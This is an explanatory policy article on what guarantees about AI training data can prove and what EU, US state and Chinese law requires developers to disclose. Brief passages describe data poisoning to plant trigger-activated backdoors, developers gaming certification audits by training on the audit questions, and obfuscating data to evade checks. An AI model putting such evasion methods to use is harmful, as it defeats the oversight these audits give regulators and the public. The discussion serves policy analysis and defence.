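# Formal guarantees about AI training data as regulatory requirements

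## What a guarantee about training data is

Training data is the material from which a machine learning model acquires its abilities: mostly text, but also images, sound, video and the model's own scored attempts at tasks. A large language model begins as a set of random numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them batch by batch until the model predicts the data well. The choice of data therefore bears on what the model knows, whose work it draws on and how it behaves. Governments have begun to put questions about it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. (The EU AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many systems.)

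Outsiders can seldom check what a developer says about its training data. Most developers keep their data secret, and a finished model contains no readable list of what went into it. Questioning the model does not settle the matter either, because a model can memorise a document without ever reciting it, and even determined attempts at extraction recover only part of the data (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). Outsiders therefore have to rely on a guarantee about training data, which combines a claim about the data with a reason to believe it. The reason may be anything from an executive's signature to a mathematical proof.

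### How data reaches a frontier model

Developers train recent models in stages, on data that can change along the way, rather than on the single frozen file that the phrase "the dataset" suggests. The clearest evidence comes from developers who publish nearly everything, such as the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models. In pretraining, the largest model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and the team changed the mixture partway through. Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The team then trained five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, looked for weak spots in the result and fine-tuned it on demonstrations aimed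 at those spots. It also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text (text written by other models) for pretraining the whole family.

Commercial developers draw on more kinds of sources. OpenAI's EU summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), lists Common Crawl (a free archive of the web), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, non-public material from partner companies, and the interactions of ChatGPT and Codex users, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. It also lists synthetic data from earlier GPT models and examples that experienced professionals wrote for the company. Training data can also consist of human judgements. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places preference tuning after pretraining and fine-tuning. In its usual form, people compare pairs of answers, and their choices are the data used to train the model towards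 the answers they prefer.

Reinforcement learning data is the least like a single file. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe environments in which the model can act, such as a copy of a code repository or an imitation spreadsheet program. Each task pairs an instruction with a grader, often an automatic test, that scores the model's attempts, and developers use the scored attempts to update the weights. Start-ups, older data-labelling firms and the developers' own staff build these tasks, which typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. Nobody can list the resulting data in advance, because the model produces it during training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, even trains its model on live customer use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the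 company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' reactions into scores, updates the model and releases it again.

So anyone making a claim about "the data" has to specify which stage they mean. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, distinguishes a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from the mix, the tokens used in pretraining. A pirated novel may be in the pool but not in the mix. Its author could reasonably object to the pool, since the developer had to copy the book to include it, whereas a regulator worried about what the model has learned would look at the mix. If an older model was trained on the novel and then generated synthetic exercises for a newer one, the newer model's training files can be free of pirated books even though some of its learning derives from them. Some data also survives only as instructions for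 regenerating it. The K2 Team released its pretraining data as files, but for the later stages it points to programs that can regenerate the data, and running them again may not produce the same text.

### The four parts of a guarantee

One definition of assurance in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim about security or privacy. This covers two of the four parts a guarantee needs, a claim and the evidence for it. The other two, which are easier to leave out, are the threat (who might make the claim false and what they are able to do) and the chance that the evidence looks good while the claim is false.

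A definition from 2023 shows all four in exact form. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, define a proof of training data as a protocol by which a developer, the prover, convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The claim is that training on an ordered dataset D\* gave the weights W\*. The threat is any prover with feasible computing power who reports some other dataset D in place of D\*. The evidence is a transcript, made up of the data, the training settings and a series of saved copies of the weights. And the chance of error has two sides:

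- the verifier must accept an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁;
- the verifier must reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Here δ₁ is the rate of false alarms and δ₂ is the soundness error, the chance that a false claim passes. The definition requires only that each be at most one half, which is enough for theory but far too loose for a regulator. Choi and colleagues say they cannot prove that their method meets the definition against every possible cheat. They tested it against a list of known attacks, and it misses small additions of undeclared data. Evidence may only partly satisfy an exact definition, so readers should still ask where the values of δ come from.

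### Six claims inside one sentence

Suppose a fictional frontier developer, Larkfield, announces that it used no stolen books or pathogen protocols (laboratory instructions for growing or altering dangerous microbes) to train its new model. This could mean any of the following, listed from the weakest promise to the strongest.

- Origin: Larkfield bought its books from named publishers and took its web pages from Common Crawl. It has a provenance record, which says where the data came from, who handled it and how they changed it.
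- Integrity: the files that entered training match, bit for bit, the files that the publishers delivered.
- Completeness: nothing entered training beyond the files in Larkfield's manifest, a complete list with a fingerprint of each.
- Exclusion: no file from the known pirate libraries entered training, and no pathogen protocol did.
- A property of the content: the data as a whole, even if a reader pieced it together from harmless-looking documents, does not contain the laboratory steps or the text of the stolen books.
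- An effect on behaviour: the finished model cannot give a user useful help with a pathogen, and cannot recite the books.

Completeness is much harder to guarantee than origin or integrity, because it concerns the files Larkfield has not disclosed as well as those it has. Shen and colleagues borrow the terms "precision" and "recall" from search engines. Precision is whether the developer really used the data it disclosed, and recall is whether it disclosed all the data it used. Methods exist for testing whether a suspect document was used, but Shen and colleagues judge recall very difficult to verify when there is no suspect document. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly distinguishes provenance, which can establish which datasets were eligible for training, from a proof about the training run itself, which is needed to show which batches the developer used.

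Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, define completeness in a way that suits streamed data. They aim for a run with "no undeclared updates", which means accounting for each change to the weights rather than each file on a disk. The trainer keeps a signed record of every change, and a verifier can ask whether a given sample was used. They have tried the scheme on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion.

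A guarantee of exclusion depends on completeness, because a search of the manifest for pirated titles will find nothing if Larkfield left them off. It also requires a way to recognise the forbidden material. An unaltered pirated file is easy to recognise, but a chapter from it pasted into a web forum is a different file. The term "pathogen protocol" has no agreed boundary, so somebody must decide whether it covers the methods section of a published virology paper.

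The order is only rough at the top, because a model's behaviour does not simply follow from the content of its training data. One model might work out a laboratory procedure from ordinary microbiology textbooks, while another might have been trained on every protocol and still refuse to repeat one. Shen and colleagues likewise argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since developers can correct for skewed data during training.

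### What the public wants it for

Most demands for such claims serve four public purposes, which don't all call for the same kind of claim. For copyright, Shen and colleagues argue that an author needs to be able to ask whether a particular book was in the data and get a yes or no. A general statement that the data includes copyrighted works is too vague to act on. Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained on their personal details needs the same kind of answer, and as of January 2026 Shen and colleagues knew of no policy that required developers to give it. Both cases call for an exclusion claim, or an admission that the developer cannot make one.

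The security concern is tampering. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners issued in May 2025. The NSA, one of those partners, highlights provenance tracking and digital signatures on trusted revisions of data. These measures address the data's origin and integrity, and they are the right ones for guarding against tampering.

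Limits on dangerous knowledge are the most demanding. The government cares about how the data affects the model's behaviour, and it may try to control that by restricting what the data contains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a developer can disguise the purpose of its training by obfuscating the data, such as biological sequences. A checker who searches for recognisable sequences would then pass the files. This concern only arises if the developer is the adversary.

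### Two threats

Almost everything about a guarantee depends on whether it is meant to stop an outsider from corrupting an honest developer's data or to stop the developer from lying about its data. An outsider might edit web pages that Larkfield's crawler will visit, a form of data poisoning, to try to plant a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger). Larkfield itself might train on a pirate library and report that it did not.

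*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes the difference as a reversal of roles. In data poisoning, the company that trains the model is the defender. When an outside auditor certifies a model, the company is the potential attacker, and a much stronger one, because it can alter all of the training data, set the weights by hand, and ignore any defence it has promised to run. A poisoning certificate proves that an output cannot change if at most k training examples were altered. This is useful against an outsider who can reach only k examples, but it gives the auditor no assurance about a company that can alter every example.

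Software engineers faced the same divide earlier. SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, compares itself to the tamper-proof seals and clean factories that make an ingredient label credible. It protects against people who interfere with a product on its way to the customer, and it can reduce the risk from a rogue employee inside an honest firm. It explicitly does not address organisations that set out to produce malicious software, and it offers no solution to a malicious producer of closed-source software.

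Conversely, proof of which files a model was trained on does not show that the files are harmless. A perfect method for proving that Larkfield trained on exactly the files in its manifest would expose a lying developer. But it would only confirm that Larkfield trained on the poisoned web page, because the page was in the manifest and neither Larkfield nor the verifier knew what was wrong with it.

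Experiments by Luck and colleagues illustrate how far a certificate can mislead when its designers underestimate the developer. Their attacker saw the audit questions beforehand, made up training data to suit them, and then trained honestly on that data. The resulting model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked throughout. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly open to such attacks.

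*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, which indicate the threats an audit covers. At the lowest, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. The second relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors. Only the highest is designed to rule out material deception. The paper called that level infeasible as of January 2026, but said it might become feasible by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. By that assessment, most audits a regulator could order today would guard against carelessness much better than against lying.

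### The cryptographic tools

Five tools recur in proposals for stronger evidence.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. With a good formula, nobody can find, in any realistic amount of time, two files that have the same hash. A hash identifies only exact copies, so a scanned novel with its page numbers removed has a different hash from the original scan.

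A hash tree (or Merkle tree) does the same for a whole collection. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The root changes if any document changes. To show that one document belongs to the collection, the developer supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, about 30 of them for a billion documents. If the tree's entries are sorted, the developer can also show that a document is absent by producing the two adjacent entries it would fall between. This proves only that the document is absent from the tree, not that the tree holds everything used in training, which is the completeness question again.

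A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge it. The signature shows who signed the file and that the file has not changed since, but it does not show that the file's contents are true.

A commitment is a published string that fixes data or a model in advance without revealing it. Luck and colleagues list two requirements. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the data or model, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later substitute different data or a different model. A plain hash is binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who has a copy of a book can hash it and look for a match. Mixing a secret random number into the calculation prevents this. Book authors might well prefer a plain hash, since it would let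 them look up their own books.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Larkfield could commit to its manifest and then prove that no hash in it appears on a regulator's list of pirated files, without showing the regulator any entries. An honest prover always succeeds, and a dishonest one has only a tiny chance of succeeding. However, the proof covers only the files listed in the manifest.

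### Five meanings of "formal"

People who ask for formal guarantees may mean any of at least five kinds of evidence.

Lawyers may use "guarantee" to mean a signed statement. Brundage and colleagues use the word this way when they define a company's representations as formal statements by its staff that certain facts are true. Such a statement is evidence because the signer risks a penalty for lying. The evidence is stronger when the penalty is larger and when someone is more likely to discover the lie.

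To a security engineer, "guarantee" suggests a cryptographic check, which a computer can repeat and which either passes or fails. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about a model's data, code and settings, each bound to the hash of the model it describes. A customer can then confirm that the claims belong to that exact model. Each claim is an attestation, a signed statement that someone or something did a thing in a stated way. The check doesn't show that the claims are true, so the customer still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

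A statistical guarantee comes with a confidence level. If an auditor draws 3,000 documents at random from Larkfield's data and finds no pathogen protocol, she can be 95% confident that fewer than one document in a thousand is a protocol. If the share were any higher, the chance of finding none in 3,000 draws would be at most about 5%. A collection of ten billion documents could still contain nearly ten million protocols. The calculation also assumes that Larkfield let her draw from the real collection.

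To mathematicians, a guarantee is a worst-case bound, a theorem that holds whatever an adversary does within stated limits. The poisoning certificate, for example, holds against an adversary who alters at most k examples. Liu and Sharma's soundness theorem bounds the chance that a run with a given number of invalid updates passes verification. Such guarantees apply only if their assumptions are true. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot break standard cryptography, which few would dispute. The fast version of their system also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or copy the behaviour of a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machines, an engineering judgement that is much easier to doubt.

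Finally, an industry body may use "guarantee" to mean conformity with a standard. A firm that claims SLSA Build Level 3 is saying that it followed a published set of practices when it built its software, and a customer can ask for a third party to certify this. The certification concerns the process, so a developer can follow an approved process for recording data even if the data includes a pirated book.

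In practice, a guarantee can combine these meanings, which can make it hard to see which one a claim depends on. Suppose Larkfield signs its manifest and then proves in zero knowledge that no entry matches the regulator's list. The proof is a worst-case result, and the signature is a legal promise. The public heard that the model used no stolen books. The proof supports that claim only if the manifest is complete, and the regulator has only Larkfield's promise that it is.

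## What the law already requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act has separate training data rules for general-purpose AI models and for high-risk AI systems, which are finished applications for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants. Only the rules for high-risk systems set a standard for data quality. Developers of general-purpose models mainly have to describe their data, in some detail to the authorities and in outline to the public.

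### High-risk systems

Article 10, which the European Commission publishes online with the July 2026 amendments, sets the quality standard. Data sets for training, validation and testing must be relevant to the system's purpose, representative enough for it and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will deal with, and suit the place and setting in which it will operate. A developer may combine data sets to meet these criteria, so a skewed set is acceptable if another makes up for it. Developers must also manage the data properly, which includes considering where it came from, how their staff labelled and cleaned it, what it is supposed to measure, which biases it might contain and what is missing.

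The phrase "to the best extent possible" means that developers must try to make their data free of errors but do not have to guarantee it. An absolute rule would be impossible to obey, because nobody can remove every mistake from a large data set, but the qualifier also leaves regulators without a numerical limit to enforce. The Commission's plain-language summary of the article, which has no legal force, omits the qualifier and describes the data as free of errors.

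Article 10 uses "complete" in a different sense from a completeness claim. Under Article 10, a set of past job applications is incomplete if it includes almost nobody over fifty. A completeness claim is about whether the developer trained on undeclared data, and Article 10 has no rule about that.

Article 15, paragraph 5 explicitly mentions data poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter how the systems behave. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The paragraph is aimed at outsiders, and a developer that doctors its own data or lies about it is not an unauthorised third party. The paragraph also does not specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand.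 Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but they need not state how many corrupted examples it could withstand.

Neither article applies to general-purpose models as such. Larkfield, the fictional developer, has no duties under Article 10 if it only sells access to its model, but it does if it builds a hiring tool on the model and sells that, because it is then the provider of a high-risk system. If a small firm builds the hiring tool on Larkfield's model instead, the firm has those duties, even though Larkfield collected most of the data. Article 10 does not specify how far back the firm must trace that data.

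These duties have also been delayed. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start (law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety laws (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

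### Documentation for the authorities

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The provider is the company that puts the model on the market, which for a frontier model is normally its developer.

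Annex XI lists what the technical documentation has to contain. On training data, it covers:

- the type and provenance of the data, and how the developer obtained and selected it;
- the methods of curation, such as cleaning and filtering;
- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics;
- the measures for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

These requirements apply only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile" of the model. The developer must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) or a national authority on request.

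The annex requires developers to describe their training data, but not to provide evidence that the descriptions are true. It does not require a manifest, a hash or a signed record of how the data changed hands. Article 53 allows the Commission to set measurement methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable", but the items it singles out are computing power and energy use.

Firms that build on a model receive less information. Annex XII entitles them to know the type and provenance of the data and the methods of curation, but not the quantity of data or how the developer selected it. The firm with the hiring tool would have to use this information to assess Larkfield's data for bias. It can ask Larkfield for more, because Article 53 requires the information to enable such firms to meet their own obligations, but the article also protects Larkfield's trade secrets.

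Developers are exempt from both kinds of documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and a description of its architecture and use, but they must still publish the summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do harm across the EU.

### The public summary

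Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content and leaves the details to a template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) appeared on 24 July, nine days before the duty began. It is a compromise between developers, copyright owners and others, who sent the AI Office more than 430 responses to its first consultation. The Commission relies on a recital of the Act (an introductory passage that explains a law's purpose) under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive" in scope instead of technically detailed.

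The summary must cover all types of data used at every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not anyone owns rights in the data. It need not cover documents that a model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

The template has three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model and describes the data in general terms: the kinds of content, the languages, the latest date of collection and the size. For size, the developer ticks one of three ranges, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. A model trained on 11 trillion tokens would therefore fall in the same range as one trained on 100 trillion. When estimating size, the developer may leave out data sets that keep changing, and it need not disclose the exact mix of sources.

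The second section lists the sources, and the amount of detail depends heavily on the type of source.

Public data sets are those that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to the "large" ones, meaning those that exceed 3% of the total size of the public data sets it used for that kind of content. It can describe the rest in general terms. Suppose Larkfield used 20 trillion tokens of public text. The threshold is then 600 billion tokens. A pirate library of 4 million books, at 100,000 tokens each, comes to 400 billion, so Larkfield could include it in a general description of its smaller data sets. The template recommends, but doesn't require, that this description mention copyrighted content.

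For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer must say only whether it has licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. It does not have to name the publishers or say how much data it received. The Commission doesn't require these details because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know them, but this doesn't help an author who wants to know whether her publisher licensed her book. For private data from other third parties, such as data brokers, the developer must name the data sets only if they are already publicly known.

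The requirements are most detailed for web pages. A developer that scrapes the web must name its crawlers, explain how they treat paywalls and opt-out signals, give the period of collection, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If Larkfield's crawler gathered text from 20 million domains, the list would have 2 million names. Those would probably account for most of the text, because a few sites are much larger than the rest, but the owners of the other 18 million could not tell from the list whether their sites were used. The Commission recommends that developers voluntarily answer individual enquiries from these owners in good faith.

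The list also covers only pages that the developer scraped or had someone else scrape. Common Crawl counts as a public data set, so a developer that took all its web text from there would name Common Crawl and list no domains.

The developer must say whether it used user data and, if so, describe the products the data came from. For synthetic data, it must name the models that generated the data. If one of those models is not on the market, the developer must give information about it, including a general description of its training data where known and where rightsholders might need it. The Commission added this requirement partly to stop developers from avoiding the other disclosures, as when a pirated novel reaches a new model only through exercises generated by an older one. The remedy is weak because a "general description" of the older model's data would be unlikely to mention the novel.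 A final category covers all other data, such as scanned books and human-written examples.

In the third section, the developer describes how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content. It does not have to reveal its internal methods.

Developers must update the summary when they train the model further on data that changes what it should include. They have up to six months, or less if the change is significant. For a model like Cursor's, which learns from users in cycles of about five hours, the summary can only describe kinds of data.

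Read as a guarantee, the summary contains claims of origin and something close to a claim of completeness. The template has a heading for every kind of source, and the Commission says the narrative descriptions are there "to ensure completeness". But completeness here means covering every category of source, and Larkfield's summary could do that without showing whether a particular file was in the data.

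The claims rest on the developer's word. The Commission expects developers to report in good faith, accurately and comprehensively. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and it can demand corrections. It will not carry out a "work-by-work assessment" or check whether specific content was used in training, so it will not look for the errors that matter most to authors. The Commission had a practical reason for this limit, since a single office could hardly adjudicate millions of individual works. An author who suspects that Larkfield used her novel therefore cannot expect the AI Office to find out, and the Commission points her towards mediation or the national courts.

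### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves much of the detail of compliance to a voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), which independent experts drafted, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under Article 53, developers may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard replaces it. Developers who do not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Under the code's own terms, signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

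The transparency chapter supplies a *Model Documentation Form*, which turns the general terms of Annex XI into boxes to fill in. The developer has about 300 words to explain how it obtained and selected the data, including how it acquired the rights to data from third parties if the public summary does not already cover this. It has another 300 words to describe how it cleaned and processed the data, and 400 to describe how it detected unsuitable sources, such as child sexual abuse material or personal data that it cannot lawfully use. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market.

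The form specifies who may see each item, and the required precision varies with the reader. For a model with 15.1 trillion tokens of text, the size of K2-Horizon's pretraining data, the developer must give the AI Office at least two significant figures (15 trillion) but a national authority only one (20 trillion). The public summary would give the amount as more than 10 trillion, and a firm that builds on the model gets no figure from the form. That firm does receive the types of data, their provenance and the curation methods without having to ask. The authorities receive their items only on request, and a request must state its legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary for the task. They must keep the answers confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information but does not require them to.

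The form covers the provenance of training data only with tick boxes, which give much less information than a provenance record: web crawling, public data sets, private data sets from third parties, user data, synthetic data and data collected by other means. The form has an entry for a cryptographic hash of the model if the developer distributes it as a file, so that others can verify that the model is authentic, but no such entry for the training data.

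The copyright chapter contains the closest thing to an exclusion claim in the EU's rules for these models. Signatories promise that their crawlers will not bypass paywalls, will obey robots.txt (a file that specifies which pages of a website crawlers should avoid), and will skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The promise is fairly precise because officials maintain the lists of infringing sites, but it covers only crawling. If Larkfield downloaded a dataset that somebody else had scraped from those sites, it would not have broken this commitment, although it might well have broken copyright law.

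Only developers of models with systemic risk need the safety and security chapter, which deals with training data in five places.

- When signatories gather background information about a risk, reviewing the training data for signs of poisoning or tampering is one of the methods the chapter lists, along with literature reviews and expert interviews.
- Filtering and cleaning training data is one example of a safety mitigation. Another, which no signatory has to adopt, is any technique that gives "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about the model's behaviour.
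- The report that developers send to the AI Office for each model must include a high-level description of the training data.
- The teams that test a model for dangerous abilities, including outside evaluators, should receive relevant training data "as appropriate" for the risk and the method.
- To reduce the risk of sabotage by insiders, signatories check training data for indications of tampering.

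The commitment to check training data for tampering is the firmest. A signatory that doesn't do the check must achieve the same aim another way. The code defines insiders to include senior managers, infiltrators and AI models themselves, which goes beyond the outside attackers covered by Article 15. But it does not specify how thorough the check must be or what rate of missed tampering is acceptable, and each company checks itself. Developers are also excused from all the security commitments for any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download.

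### The Commission's powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), that made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The most useful power for training data is probably in Article 91, which lets the Commission request a developer's documentation or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. Every request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Officials who doubted Larkfield's summary could arguably demand its full manifest. A false manifest would then be an offence in itself, though officials would still need a way to discover that it was false.

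Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do it. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 of 20 July 2026 sets out the rules for these evaluations. Evaluators may get access to the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch what the evaluators do.

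Training data is not on that list, and the regulation does not settle whether it is covered anyway. One could argue that it is, since some employees can read the data and the list is not exhaustive. But the power is to access "a general-purpose AI model", and a developer could reply that it used the data to make the model and that the data is not part of it. An auditor who wanted to draw a random sample from Larkfield's data would need either this power to cover training data or a broad reading of Article 91.

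If the Commission finds a problem, it can request under Article 93 that the developer comply, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. Fines go up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the system depends on honest reporting, the size of the fine matters a good deal, but misreporting about an individual work is unlikely to be detected.

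Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their training data summaries. A developer may leave gaps if it cannot reconstruct what it used despite its best efforts, or if doing so would be a disproportionate burden, but it must identify and justify the gaps. This is a sensible concession to poor record-keeping, though for some older models nobody, including the developer, may ever be able to give a full account of the training data.

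### American state laws

Among the main American state laws on advanced AI, only California's AB 2013 deals directly with training data. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data sets. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022. The statute lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data sets, the number of data points (in ranges if the developer prefers), whether the data includes personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, the dates of collection and first use, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

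AB 2013 goes further than the EU template in some respects, notably in its request for the datasets' owners. It is looser in others, because California has no official form and requires no list of domains. The law also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition. Developers can answer several of the items with just a yes, which tells the reader very little. Almost every large model, for example, has been trained on some copyrighted text.

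xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California's attorney general in federal court on 29 December 2025 over the state's training data disclosure law. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 the judge declined to suspend the law while the case went on. The trade secrets argument would be stronger against a duty to publish a full manifest than against a duty to publish a summary. It would be weaker if developers only had to show the manifest to a regulator in confidence.

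California's other law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and addresses catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. None of these documents has to describe training data. The law also forbids these developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, which can cover training data indirectly, but only when a framework makes promises about it. If Larkfield's framework promised to filter pathogen protocols out of its training data and Larkfield did not do so, a statement that it was complying could break the law.

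New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors test whether a developer has followed its own framework, they will have reason to examine training data only where the framework covers it.

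### China

China regulates what training data may contain as well as what developers must disclose about it. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 7, providers must use data from lawful sources, must not infringe intellectual property rights, and need consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the quality of the data, including its accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Article 8 requires providers to give data labelers clear rules and to check samples of their work.

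Under Article 19 of China's measures, a provider must explain to inspectors the source, scale and types of its training data and its labelling rules, but it does not have to publish a summary. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment and an entry in the government's register of algorithms, and a national standard sets numerical limits on the share of unacceptable material in a sample. On paper, China requires stronger claims than the EU, because Article 7 rules out whole classes of data. But no provider could show that every document in a collection of trillions of tokens was lawful, so much depends on what inspectors choose to accept.

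### The duties and the six claims

The table matches each duty to the claims in the Larkfield example: origin, integrity, completeness, exclusion, a property of the content and an effect on behaviour. None of the duties requires a developer to prove that it used the declared files, or that it used no others.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Closest claim about the data | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
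| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Property of the content: relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | The developer's own data management |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | The same | Integrity, against outsiders only | Security measures "where appropriate" |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | Origin, with a description of selection and filtering | Documentation that the authorities can request, with fines for false answers |
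| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | All providers of general-purpose models | Origin, and completeness by category of source | A public statement in good faith, with no check of individual works |
| Code of Practice, copyright chapter | Signatories | Exclusion of listed piracy sites from the developer's own crawling | The developer's promise |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Integrity, including against insiders | The developer's own checks for tampering |
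| California, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Origin, and yes-or-no answers about some properties of the content | A public statement, with no penalty in the statute itself |
| California, SB 53; New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | None directly; the laws are about dangerous effects of the model | Published frameworks and incident reports, plus independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
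| China, Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Exclusion of unlawful data, and properties of the content such as accuracy | Explanations to inspectors, and security assessments for some services |

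## What the first EU public summaries disclose

In January 2026, more than five months after Article 53(1)(d) began requiring public summaries of training content, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They used search engines and AI web search, then manually checked model repositories, compliance pages and technical reports. After widening the search to an index of open-source models, they had four summaries, all from smaller developers: Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss Apertus family, the Polish model Bielik and Bria 3.2. They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not carry its title.

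### How the researchers scored them

The team broke the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives contact details. One evaluator marked each check as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second reviewed the marks. The team gave important questions more weight. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension to estimate whether a reader could act on the information. The team converted both scores to letter grades.

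Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Bielik scored 88% and 71%, losing marks because its developers referred readers to outside papers for details of the public datasets. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. The company answered a question about its use of public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

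These grades measure how well a developer filled in a form. The evaluators had the documents but not the training data, so they could not tell whether an answer was true. Bria got 87% and 95% while disclosing little, because it reported using only licensed data, and the template has few questions about licensed data.

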